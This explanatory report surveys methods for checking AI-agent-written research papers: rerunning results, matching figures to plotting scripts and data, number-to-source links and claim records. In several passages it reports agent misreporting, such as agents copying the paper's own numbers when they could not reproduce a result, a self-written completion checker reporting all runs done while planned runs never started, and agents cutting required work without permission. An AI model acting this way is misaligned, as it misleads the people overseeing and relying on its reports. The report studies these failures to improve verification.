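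Each of the five values has to be the same statistic as the one in the paper, here an average over three seeds. A single seed's error would vary about 1.7 times as much (the square root of three), so comparing it with an interval built from averages would produce false mismatches. Wang and colleagues also require the people doing the reruns to choose any unspecified seeds before they see a score, and forbid them to repeat a valid run to get closer to the published value. A new result outside the interval counts as a mismatch, even if it is better than the published one.

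They applied this rule to 1,463 results from 36 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had selected as highlights in 2026. The published number was compatible with the reruns for 70.3% of the results and incompatible for 12.5%. Missing files or faulty code prevented reruns of another 12.7%, and 4.4% needed too much computing power or access that was restricted. Among the results that people could rerun, about 15% were incompatible, while chance should account for at most about 5%. Since even well-regarded conference papers contain a fair number of results that don't reproduce, one mismatch in an agent's paper is not a sign of confabulation.

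A rerun may also fail because of the agent doing it. Wang and colleagues gave four models the original code for the 1,029 results that people had reproduced, and on average the models reproduced only 76.4%. The average rose to 92.6% when the models instead received a cleaned-up version of the project with setup scripts and a guide, so most of the failures with the original code came from difficulty working out what to run.

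### Long runs, missing files and cost

Dong and colleagues tried their checklist at STAI-X 2026, a machine learning conference, on 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. The agent had 30 minutes for each, which was too short for a full reproduction of 68 of them. 85 checks produced no new output, but only 17 of those found something the authors needed to explain or repair. Three of the 48 checks that did produce output also led to a request, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

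With so little time, checkers look for shortcuts. One is to load the authors' trained model and repeat only the evaluation, as Wang and colleagues did for 398 of their 1,029 results. This can confirm a score, but not how the authors trained the model. A weaker shortcut is to rebuild a table from saved numbers. The checklist for one STAI-X paper called for this, and the agent found nothing wrong in the three audits where it followed the checklist. In an audit with a blank checklist, the agent traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

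Missing data is a harder limit, since privacy rules may prevent authors from sharing it at all. It can also make the check unreliable. Dong and colleagues cite a study of social science papers in which agents that lacked the materials to reproduce a result sometimes returned the number printed in the paper. Copying numbers this way would make every result appear verified, even a wrong one. For this reason, Wang and colleagues have a separate program trace every new value to the script and log that produced it.

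Repeated audits don't always agree. When Dong and colleagues audited the same 39 results three times, the agent flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them as needing action from the authors. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger exercise in 2026, in which 1,221 volunteers with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers had to withdraw one claim that a paper was wrong, because the people reproducing it had compared running times in different units.

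A repeat audit by Dong and colleagues took a median of 40 minutes per paper and used about 25 million tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, that is about $25, whereas writing a paper with FARS cost $1,120. Reading alone takes far fewer tokens, about 0.76 million for Dude. But the STAI-X audits skipped most long experiments. Wang and colleagues allowed each paper up to 24 hours on eight high-end GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, and some of their sampled papers needed more computing power than they could provide.

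## Checking that a figure shows what the code and data produced

The test sentence refers to Figure 3, which can be wrong even if rerunning the experiment gives 0.045 again, because an agent often draws a figure with a separate script and stores it as its own image file. Suppose Figure 3 is a bar chart with one bar for the agent's encoder and one for reference 12, and its caption reads "Mean relative error over three seeds. Error bars show the standard deviation."

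This check has less evidence behind it than any of the checks so far. Researchers have measured how well models read charts and how often models notice that a figure contradicts its text. But nobody seems to have measured how often the result plots in agent-written papers differ from the data behind them, or how well a complete checking procedure would catch those differences. The closest work is *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research* (2026), which audits the charts that web-searching agents put in their reports. It compares each number with the source given for the chart and searches the web if that source isn't enough to verify the number. However, those numbers come from other people's publications, not from the agent's own runs.

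### How a figure and its data part company

| What went wrong | What it could look like in Figure 3 |
|---|---|
| The plot is left over from an earlier run | The encoder's bar stands at 0.052, last week's result |
| Someone typed the values into the script | The script contains the number 0.045 and never opens a result file |
| The script filters or smooths the data without notice | It drops the worst seed before averaging |
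| The labels are swapped | The encoder's name is under the other paper's bar |
| The error bars show something else | They show the standard error, not the standard deviation |
| Someone edited the image or generated it without data | An image model drew bars of plausible height |
| The caption describes another plot | The bars show a single seed, not a mean over three |

Besides the plotting script, Shen and colleagues check for typed-in values in output templates, which a program fills in to make a report. Labels can also be wrong when an agent repeats someone else's experiment on a smaller scale. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) instructs its replicating agent not to copy an axis label such as "85M params" from the original paper if it ran something else, and tells it that agents lose easy points on this kind of honesty.

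Human authors make these mistakes too. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a collection of inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in papers, sorts them into 15 categories. Mismatches between a figure and the text are among the most common. *FMMD* (2026), a dataset of open peer reviews, includes cases where the text cites a figure for a conclusion that the figure doesn't support, an error that inspecting the plotting script wouldn't reveal.

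Result plots are the easiest figures to check because, as Kong and colleagues point out, they come from structured data and a checker can run the plotting code. A method diagram can only be compared with its description. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram whose caption describes the third of three setups as taking text as its input, while the drawing shows a photograph as the input. For photographs and microscope images, commercial tools such as Proofig and Imagetwin search for duplicated or manipulated areas.

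### Working through Figure 3

The following procedure combines ordinary programming practice with the checks described earlier. It requires the agent's plotting script and result files.

The checker begins by finding the script that writes the image. The paper's LaTeX source gives the name of the image file, say fig3_error.pdf, and searching the repository for that name should lead to the script. If the script builds the name from parts, the checker can search for the command that saves an image, such as "savefig" in the Python plotting library Matplotlib. If two scripts write to the same file name, the log may show which ran last. If no script writes the file, the figure may still be right, but the checker has to use the methods for figures without a script.

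Next, the checker reads the script backwards from the save command to see where each plotted value comes from. The encoder's 0.045 should come from a result file. The 0.061 comes from another paper, so somebody had to type it in. A typed-in value is acceptable if it has a source. The 0.061 belongs to the older encoder in reference 12, so a bar labelled "[12]" misleads readers in the same way as the text. The checker should also note any line that drops rows, averages neighbouring points, caps extreme values or cuts off an axis. These are legitimate if the paper mentions them.

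The checker then copies the script and the result files into an empty directory and runs the script there, so nobody can mistake an old image for new output. If the script stops because it needs a file that isn't among the results, the figure depends on something besides those results.

During this run, the checker records the arrays, or lists of numbers, that the script passes to the plotting library. It can wrap the plotting functions so that they save their inputs before drawing, or it can read the values back from the finished figure object, which in Matplotlib holds the height of every bar and the points of every line. Reading the values back also catches changes the script makes after the first drawing command. The checker should also record the labels and axis limits.

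Suppose the result files give errors of 0.041, 0.045 and 0.049 for the three seeds. The comparison might then come out like this:

| Item | Result files | Plotted | Caption or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of encoder's bar | Mean of 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Length of encoder's error bar, each way | Standard deviation of 0.004 | 0.0023 | "Standard deviation" |
| Height of bar for reference 12 | No entry | 0.061, typed in | 0.061 |
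| Number of seeds | 3 | 3, averaged | Three |

The second row has an error. The plotted 0.0023 is 0.004 divided by the square root of three, which is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the mean is. The caption labels the bars as the standard deviation, the spread between seeds, so a reader who trusts it will think the encoder was about 1.7 times as consistent as it was. The bars are drawn correctly as standard errors, so changing one word of the caption would fix the problem.

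Finally, the checker compares the new image with the published one side by side to catch a leftover or edited image. If the published bar is at 0.052 and the new one is at 0.045, the script and data are fine but the paper contains the wrong file. The checker should also look at the legend, tick marks and axis ranges, because the right numbers can still appear under the wrong names or on an axis that exaggerates the difference.

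### Why comparing the image files misfires

Comparing the two images automatically would be quicker. The strictest method uses a file hash, a short fingerprint calculated from every byte in a file. If the hashes match, the files are the same. A mismatch is almost no evidence that the charts look different, because the plotting library can change the hash by writing the date or its version number into the file.

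Comparing pixels ignores the hidden text but has similar problems. If the checker's computer lacks a font, the library substitutes another, and the wider or narrower labels can move the whole plot. A new version of the library may change the default colours or line widths. Some scripts scatter overlapping points at random to make them visible, or estimate an uncertainty band by random resampling, so the picture differs slightly on each run unless the random seed is fixed.

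Allowing for these differences makes the comparison too lenient. In an image of 600 by 400 pixels whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 0.07 over 300 pixels, raising the encoder's bar from 0.045 to 0.047 adds about 9 rows of pixels. If the bar is 100 pixels wide, that changes 900 of 240,000 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. A harmless font substitution could easily change more, so any threshold that allows it would also allow the wrong value.

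More sophisticated similarity measures don't solve this. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *ChartJudgeBench* that visibly flawed charts can still score highly on five common image-similarity measures. Comparing arrays avoids the problem because they don't contain fonts or colours. The checker can also set a tolerance in the units of the result, such as half a unit in the last reported decimal place.

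*DEEPCHART* (2026), a benchmark for generated charts, scores separately whether a model extracted the right source values, calculated the right values from them, and drew the chart properly. A checker can also locate an error by examining these steps separately. For example, if the plotted arrays match the result files but the picture looks wrong, the error is in the drawing step.

The 2025 models that Wu and colleagues tested made too many errors to replace a person in the final visual comparison of the two images. The researchers gave 26 models 315 charts that other models had redrawn from an original, and asked them to accept or reject each one. People had judged about half of the redrawn charts faithful. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 75.6%, but accepted 42% of the flawed charts. GPT-5.2 was almost as accurate, at 74.3%, and accepted only 16% of the flawed charts, but it rejected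 35% of the good ones. Many of the open models accepted nearly everything. Newer models may well be better.

### Reading values from a figure without its script

Without the script, the checker can try to recover the numbers from the published figure and compare them with the text and any result files. How well this works depends on how the figure is stored.

A vector graphic, which is common in PDF papers, stores drawing commands such as "draw a rectangle from this point to that one". Its coordinates are page positions, and two tick marks are enough to convert them. If ticks at heights y₁ and y₂ stand for values v₁ and v₂, a point at height y has the value

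v = v₁ + (y − y₁) × (v₂ − v₁) / (y₂ − y₁)

Suppose the tick for 0 is 50 points above the bottom of the page, the tick for 0.06 is at 290 points, and the encoder's bar ends at 230. Then v = 180 × 0.06 / 240 = 0.045. If the file stores positions to a hundredth of a point, the reading is accurate to about 0.000003, which is far finer than the paper's rounding. On a logarithmic axis, the same formula works with the logarithms of the values. ChartDetective, a research tool, automates part of this work.

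Other figures are grids of pixels. People usually read these with a program such as WebPlotDigitizer, in which they mark known points on the axes and then click on each bar or data point. In the 600 by 400 image, one pixel of height represents about 0.0002, so a careful person could tell 0.045 from 0.043. The work is slow, and people make errors. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) cites a study in which two people used a similar program on figures from clinical trials, and their readings agreed with the original data in 75% and 73% of cases.

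Vision models are much faster. The most relevant tests use charts without printed values, because a model can copy a printed value without judging any distances. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, collected 3,600 such charts containing 33,757 values. They gave each model an empty table to fill in and measured its error as

error = (1/n) × Σ |v̂ᵢ − vᵢ| / V_max × 100%

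where v̂ᵢ is the model's reading, vᵢ is the true value, n is the number of values and V_max is the largest value in the chart. The best general-purpose model, GLM-4.5V, had an average error of 5.9%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 6.7% and GPT-4.1 with 7.5%. A small model that He and colleagues trained for the task reached 4.9%.

Errors of this size are too large for checking the test sentence. GLM-4.5V did better on bar charts, with an average error of 3.8%, but on a chart whose tallest bar is 0.061, that is still 0.0023. This is more than the 0.002 difference between the encoder's 0.045 and reference 12's actual 0.043. A vision model could tell that a bar is nearer 0.06 than 0.045, and so catch a swapped label or a badly outdated plot, but it couldn't confirm the third decimal place.

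The mistakes are also hard to spot because the tables usually have the right structure even when the numbers are wrong. In an earlier trial by He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a table with the right rows and columns for 97% of 200 charts.

Some published scores are much higher. Carstensen tested nine models on 300 synthetic charts, and they scored from 79.1% (Mistral Large 3) to 96.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) on a measure that combines precision and recall. Some of those charts had printed values. The test counted a number as correct if it was within 5% of the true value, so 0.043 would have passed for 0.045. The test also ignored which series a number belonged to, so a model that swapped the two bars would have received full marks. Carstensen explains both limits and says users must check every extracted value against the figure.

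Crowded charts are harder for some models than for others. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, drew 1,000 charts from World Bank data, with seven times as many data points on average as the charts in ChartQA, a standard test. Their score, out of 100, takes the labels into account as well as the values:

| Model | ChartQA | World Bank charts |
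|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8 | 51.3 |

The three models score about the same on the standard test, where many charts have printed values, but their scores differ widely on the other test. Anyone choosing a model for this job should try it on charts like the ones they need to check.

Berkane and colleagues also found that when a model's repeated readings of a chart disagree more, the results tend to be less accurate. They take the median of the readings for each value and measure how far a typical reading is from that median. Suppose five readings of the encoder's bar are 0.044, 0.045, 0.045, 0.046 and 0.052. The median is 0.045, which the one bad reading doesn't change, and the typical distance from it is 0.001, or about 2%. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misreading the scale of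 an axis.

### Comparing a figure with its caption and text

A checker with only the finished paper can at least ask whether the figure agrees with the words around it. Samsonau's sciwrite-lint has four checks for this:

- the caption against what the figure shows
- the description in the text against the figure
- the axis labels and units against the text
- the data in a figure against a table of the same data

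Samsonau uses a small open vision model to describe each figure in words and a small open text model to compare the descriptions with the paper. The text model receives only the descriptions of the figures, so it can't check anything they leave out. In a test with 62 planted figure errors, the larger of two vision models found all of them and the smaller found 85%. Samsonau has not yet tested the four checks themselves on a large scale or measured their false alarms. The checks can't cover vector graphics in a bare PDF, even though a program could read numbers most exactly from those figures.

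Real contradictions are much harder to find than the perfect score suggests. Zhang and colleagues had six models review 31 complete manuscripts without telling the models that anything was wrong. Each manuscript had a mismatch between figure and text that a peer reviewer had documented. Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of these 47 successful reviews. The 3.3% is probably too high, because two people checked 19 of the 47 and confirmed only 10.

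The models discussed figures without comparing them with the text. They mentioned the flawed figure hardly more often than a sound one nearby. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| What the models received | Reviews that identified the contradiction |
|---|---|
| The paper and a neutral request for a review | 4.3% |
| The same, with the flawed figure named but not called flawed | 20.4% |
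| A shortlist of figures that the model chose itself | 4.8% |

A general instruction to look for contradictions didn't help, and neither did highlighting the whole figure. The model's own top three choices of figure included the flawed one in only 34% of runs. It is therefore better to give a model one figure at a time and name it, which a program can easily do for every figure in a paper. Models would still miss about four in five contradictions, at least as of early 2026.

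A small open model found every planted error, while much stronger models missed most real ones. The planted errors were probably more obvious, and it may also have helped that sciwrite-lint examines each figure separately. The two tests also measure different things, so the perfect score is not an estimate of the share of real figure errors that the program would catch.

Part of the difficulty seems to be the chart format itself. *Format Matters* (2025) tested models on verifying claims about the same data shown as tables and as charts. The models did worse with charts, while people did about equally well with both. *SciClaimEval* (2026) also found that the best model did much worse than people on claims about figures. One possible reason, which *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026) investigates, is that a model takes in the relevant part of a chart but doesn't use it in its answer. A checker who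 has recorded the plotted arrays can avoid much of this problem by giving the model the numbers as a table.

Models may also do worse when a chart isn't what they expect. In *Chartographer* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% of one set of questions correctly, but only 53% after the charts were altered. On another set its score rose from 68% to 73%, so the drop doesn't happen with every kind of chart. This matters because a figure check looks for charts that differ from what the text leads a reader to expect.

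### What existing tools regenerate and compare

Some tools come close to the full procedure. FabScore includes figures among the claims it checks. *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science*, a case study by Bibal, Minton and colleagues (2025), describes OpenPub, a program intended to help readers regenerate every figure and table in a paper. OpenPub reads the paper with its code and data and writes a notebook with a section for each figure and table. Where the code for a figure is missing, it inserts a placeholder and prompts the author to supply the code.

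For a 2011 study of corals, the notebook had a part for 10 of the 11 figures and tables, but this count doesn't show whether it reproduced the published versions. In another test, two people used OpenPub to reproduce a 2014 paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups. Each needed about an hour, compared with 33 hours for a researcher in an earlier study. The hour doesn't include the work of Bibal and colleagues, who had first played the part of the paper's authors and supplied everything the program asked for. They left the comparison of new and published results for later, but suggest that the program should at least detect when a paper reports five clusters and the new run finds none.

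An August 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues found the same gap more generally. Systems that draw charts often check that the result is legible and plausible, but not that the bars have the right heights. When a model edits an existing chart, it may change a value without anyone noticing, and no widely adopted tool extracts the data from the edited chart and compares it with the source. Ding and colleagues add that a model that misreads charts can't be relied on to check charts drawn by a model. In a small test in *ChartFI* (2026), when a model extracted a wrong table from a chart, the code that checked a description against that table also gave wrong verdicts.

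*ChartRevise* (2026) checks the program that draws a chart rather than the image. Its protocol checks whether an edit made every requested change, updated whatever depends on it, and left everything else alone. It agreed with human judgement on 93% of the outputs examined. This works only if the checker has the program. The three designers interviewed for *ChartRevive* (2026) reported that, for charts that exist only as images, they still had to verify the extracted data by hand.

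Even a careful audit can fail to check a figure against its data. Wang and colleagues, who built XCIENTIST, audited one of its finished reports. They compared the reported scores with the source data and the parameter values with the code, and found no substantive mismatch. For the figures, they checked that each was in an appropriate section.

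## Writing analyses so that every number carries its source

The checks described so far start from a finished paper and work backwards to find where each item came from. The alternative is to keep that information while writing. An author or agent can have a program read each number from a result file and insert it into the paper. Statisticians have long worked this way with tools such as knitr, which runs the code embedded in a document and prints the output in its place.

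### A number that nobody types

In the simplest form, the analysis script saves each result under a descriptive name, called a key. For the encoder experiment, the result file might contain:

```
{
  "encoder.seeds": 3,
  "encoder.rel_error.mean": 0.045,
  "encoder.rel_error.std": 0.004
}
```

The writer then puts the key, not the number, into the paper's LaTeX source:

```
Over \result{encoder.seeds} seeds the encoder's mean relative
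error was \result{encoder.rel_error.mean}.
```

Here `\result` is a macro, a short command that LaTeX replaces with other text. Each time someone builds the PDF, a program reads the result file, rounds the values and passes them to the macro. The reader sees "Over 3 seeds the encoder's mean relative error was 0.045." The macro should stop the build if a key doesn't exist. Otherwise the PDF may have a gap where the number belongs.

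Nobody retypes the 0.045, so a digit can't get dropped in copying. The abstract and the table always show the same value if both use the same key, and if a new run changes the error to 0.047, the next build updates every sentence that reports it. A value can still go stale if somebody changes the script without running it again. To catch this, the script can save the version of the code with the results, and the build can stop if the current code is different.

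The comparison with reference 12 can work the same way. Somebody has to type the 0.061 once, but it can go into a separate file of published values. A key like `ref12.older_encoder.rel_error` would make it obvious that the number isn't the result of reference 12's own encoder. The build can also test whether the agent's error is lower before it accepts the word "below". The test passes against the older encoder's 0.061 and fails against the new encoder's 0.043.

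The macro prints the value for whatever key the writer chooses, even if the key is wrong. An agent could insert the key for the standard deviation and repeat the mistake from *Into the Unknown*, but anyone who opened the LaTeX source would see the wrong key. The macro names the result explicitly, while the checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built for ordinary result files has to infer from shared words which result a sentence refers to.

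Macros don't help if the script runs the wrong analysis, such as testing the encoder on its own training data. An agent can also ignore the macros and type a number directly, so the build should search the results section for typed digits.

### Links from the PDF back to the code

A reader with only the PDF can't see the keys. The data-to-paper system, from the Technion in Israel, addresses this with clickable links. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system takes a dataset through 17 steps to a finished manuscript. A controlling program runs the language model's code and records which lines produced each output file.

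Before the language model writes the results section, the program gives every number in the tables and other output a unique label. The language model must attach the matching label to each number it uses. If it needs a number that isn't in the output, it has to supply a formula and a short explanation. For example, a statistical model might give a coefficient of 0.405 for smoking. Readers will find this easier to understand as an odds ratio, the factor by which smoking multiplies the odds of a disease. The language model would write the formula exp(0.405), and the program would calculate 1.50 and list the formula in an appendix.

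The program then uses fixed rules to check that every number has a correctly labelled link. If a value is missing, the model has to write a placeholder, which makes the program abandon the run. In the finished PDF, a reader can click from a number to the note explaining it, then to the table, the output file and the lines of code.

In the version published in the journal *NEJM AI*, Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony (2024) report how often the system's papers were wrong. The system ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates are out of date. On two simple datasets, 2 of 10 papers had fundamental errors. The system failed 90% of the time when it had to compare a wide range of methods for predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube, but only 10–20% of the time when it had fewer methods to compare. It also mishandled a complicated set of infection records, for example by merging two files incorrectly.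 With about 15 short comments from a person, it produced a sound paper from the same records.

These rates don't measure the benefit of the links, because the team added the links after generating most of the papers. Links would probably have prevented few of the errors. In all ten papers on the simple datasets, the tables matched the output of the code and the text quoted the key numbers correctly. One of the two bad papers used the wrong analysis, and the other drew conclusions that its analysis couldn't support.

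### Source tags in a 2026 system

*ScientistOne* describes a Google research agent of the same name, which keeps similar records. Before drafting the paper, a language model writes an outline that tags each factual claim with its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log. A program checks that the evidence exists and that the headline score matches the selected run's. After the draft is written, a claim verifier compares each number with its log line, and a model rewrites or removes the claims that fail.

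The rule about the headline score prevents an error that a link alone would not. In the same tests, a later version of The AI Scientist reported a score of 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. The higher number was a real result from an ablation experiment, so a link to the ablation file would have been valid. The writing model had received summaries of every stage of the work and used a score from the wrong one. Mistakes of this kind explain four of the seven papers in which that system's reported score failed to reproduce.

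ScientistOne's verifier passed 627 of the 639 numerical claims in 15 papers. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, as when the program treated the "80GB" in a GPU description as an experimental result. But the same verifier screens the drafts, so its pass rate isn't an independent test. It also accepts any difference of up to 5%, so it would accept 0.043 in place of 0.045.

Rerunning the code gives better evidence. The reported score matched the new one in all 12 papers for which this test was possible.

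The wording of the papers was less reliable than the numbers. One paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a model. The verifier also missed exaggerations such as "near-optimal". The system removes the tags from the final text, so someone who receives only the paper can't follow them. Meng and Pfister (2026) describe the system in *Science One Framework* as an experimental prototype that is not ready for production.

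### Kosmos and the linked statements that are wrong

Kosmos leaves the links in its reports. According to Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos*, a reader can use the company's platform to trace each conclusion to the lines of code or the passages in the literature behind it. Mitchener and colleagues tested how often such statements are right. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists with relevant expertise to mark each as supported or refuted. The published percentages imply these counts:

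| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

About a fifth of the statements were wrong even though each one had a source. The scientists checked them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They reanalysed the data, searched the literature, or judged whether an interpretation followed from its context. The audit therefore measures whether the statements are true, not whether the cited sources support them. The figures don't show whether a refuted statement came from an error in the notebook or from Kosmos misreporting a correct one.

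In one published example, the error seems to be in the notebook itself. Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between a type of fat and the compound carnosine in mouse brains. The scientist who repeated the analysis found only a weak correlation that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3), and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. A link would take the reader to the code that produced the correlation, but to find the mistake, the reader would still have to compare the code's values with the original data, mouse by mouse.

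Interpretations are harder to check because no line of code contains them. In another example, Kosmos reported that one group of fats made up 31.0% of a class of brain lipids in chilled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. It interpreted the difference as a sign that the brain remodels its membranes to cope with cold. The scientist replied that the difference might be too small to matter, and pointed out that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%. Kosmos had reported the numbers correctly, so checking them against the notebook would not have revealed the problem.

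The 57.9% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 19 statements. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%. It may also be too high, since the scientists had to assume that the context they received was correct, and some of the results behind an interpretation may be wrong. *Announcing Kosmos* gives the overall figure as the share of "conclusions" that are accurate, but most of the 102 statements were single findings from the data or the literature. The rate was much lower for the statements closest to what a reader would call a conclusion.

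Checking a whole report by hand is slow because an average report contains three or four narratives of 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. Mitchener and colleagues say that every claim is traceable but acknowledge that no automated method can reliably check its accuracy.

### Recording claims as well as files

Links like these are easier to use if every system records them in the same way. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for this in 2013, called PROV. It has three main terms:

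- An *entity* is a thing, such as a dataset, a script or a result file.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a training run.
- An *agent* is whoever or whatever is responsible, which may be a person, an organisation or a program.

For the encoder experiment, a PROV record would list the training run as an activity, the sensor data and script it used as entities, the result file it generated as another entity, and the AI system responsible for the run as an agent. Anyone could then trace the result file back to the data. This kind of logging for automated research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues point out that the "robot scientists" of the 2000s, which ran experiments on yeast, already kept machine-readable records of their hypotheses and where their results came from.

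This kind of record shows where a sentence came from, but not whether the evidence supports it. An agent can read the right log, write a draft from it and still get the number wrong. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, an August 2026 proposal from Argonne National Laboratory, would therefore give each claim its own record, linked to its evidence and to the outcome of every check.

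Its worked example is an agent that claims a gain in accuracy of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The trace, which is the log of events, contains six records:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Experiment log | An identifier, a hash of the file and the location of its table of results |
| Draft | An identifier and a hash of the text |
| Extraction | The step that took the claim out of the draft, and the version of the program that did it |
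| Claim | The sentence, with a link to the row and value in the log that should support it |
| Verification | The step that compared the claim with the log |
| Verdict | "Unsupported", with the claimed value and the value from the log |

Suppose the logged accuracy is 83.2% for the old method and 84.7% for the new one. The gain is 1.5 points, so the checker would record 4.2 as the claimed gain and 1.5 as the logged one. A reviewer could list all unsupported claims in the final draft and find this one without reading thousands of model calls. If the agent then corrected the sentence, the trace would keep the old claim and its verdict alongside the new version.

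The proposal specifies what the checker should read and report but includes no working version. It suggests giving reviewers papers with and without such traces and timing how long they take to find unsupported claims, to test whether the extra records are worth having. If the extraction step linked a claim to the wrong row of the log, the checker would compare the claim with the wrong value.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a writing procedure that people can use now with an ordinary chatbot. It separates claims that rest on literature from claims that rest on artifacts. The record for a literature claim needs an identifier for the cited work. The record for a reported number needs a file, a run identifier or a hash, and may include the code version and the seed. The model labels each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for something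 missing. A person has to approve the work at eight points, and the changed text goes back for checking after any edit that adds a number or a comparison.

These rules are instructions to a model and a person, and no program enforces them. The main test so far covers only claims based on the literature. Jha and colleagues gave two commercial models writing tasks in which some of the evidence was missing. Without the rules, the models fabricated up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out a gap. With the rules, they fabricated none and marked the gaps with placeholders. Results for claims based on artifacts are only preliminary.

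### When the code can't be shared

Companies often keep code private, and sharing it has become less common even in a field that depends on it. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences they examined. They propose that authors should at least submit their experiment logs, model outputs and the code that calculates the scores. The proposal is for papers in general, but an agent's logs would serve the same purpose.

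A reviewer would compare the logs with the paper, then run the scoring code on the saved output. For the encoder, that output would be its predictions for the test data, so the reviewer could recalculate the 0.045 without seeing the encoder. In a small trial with five reviewers, this took about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. The published paper would then show whether its logs were consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable.

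Checking saved logs is a much weaker test than running the original code. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the saved output, and that logs don't reliably show whether test data leaked into training. Logs do make it harder to report an experiment that never happened, because someone would have to invent a believable record of the whole run.

### What the records cost and who should write them

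Keeping everything from a long run takes a lot of storage. The Argonne proposal suggests saving only an identifier and a hash for most files, and detailed evidence links for selected claims. A common type of hash, SHA-256, takes 32 bytes regardless of file size, so 10,000 of them fit into 320 kilobytes. A hash can confirm that a file is the one the agent used, but it can't restore a deleted file, so the files behind the main results have to be kept in full.

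Some evidence, such as patient records, is private, and a detailed trace can itself reveal confidential information. The proposal would let a laboratory hide an entry's content but not its existence, so a checker could tell private evidence from missing evidence. Without access to the content, the checker would still have to class the claim as unverifiable.

Records are also only as trustworthy as whoever writes them. Suppose the encoder run crashes and the agent creates a result file by hand, with 0.045 under the correct key. The macro will print the number, the link will lead to the file, and the printed number will match the one in the file. Asking the agent to review its own record is a poor safeguard, because agents tend to be lenient with their own work.

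Results are safer when a separate program runs the experiment and saves them where the agent can't change them. The controlling program in data-to-paper runs the code itself, and Meng and Pfister describe a read-only record of the scores in Google's system. Each log entry can also include a hash of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old entry, the next entry's hash no longer matches it. This reveals later changes but doesn't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it.

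A separate program will also run a dishonest or badly written script as it stands. For example, FabScore found a script that added random noise to a fixed success rate. Even with every safeguard described here, the program would have saved that script's output under the right key, and the paper would have linked to it correctly. Only someone who followed the link and read the script would see the fault.

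## How far the checkers themselves can be trusted

The checker could be the agent that wrote the analysis, a second language model, an AI reviewer or a person. Each misses errors, often for different reasons.

### The agent that did the work

In *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of open research problems, researchers restarted agents that had stopped and had them assess their own work. The researchers then read 64 randomly chosen runs and found lenient self-verification in 58, meaning that the agent took a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs the agent noticed an unmet requirement but wrote it down or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21 it cut back the required work without permission.

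A completion check can be accurate and still miss planned work that never started. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a parameter, 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments listed them only at 7. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launcher. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although the four runs planned at 6 had never started. In later reviews, the agent relied on this report and never compared it with the original plan.

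The checker could have caught a run that crashed, but not one missing from the launch list, because it had no other source for what should have run. Suppose the plan for the encoder experiment called for three seeds and the launch list included only two. A checker that reads the launch list will report 2 of 2 runs, while one that reads the plan will report 2 of 3. A check therefore needs a source that doesn't derive from what it checks. The benchmark's instructions asked for such a source, a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs.

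### A second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model finds errors that the original one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors, in the original conversation and in new ones, and so did three models from two other companies.

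Two reviews by the same model in separate new conversations found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors compared with 82 on the 29 pieces for which no session failed, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement may therefore come from mixing models or from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, and Song acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Using a different model didn't always help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had an F1 score of 24.0, compared with 27.1 for the original model reviewing its own work in the same conversation.

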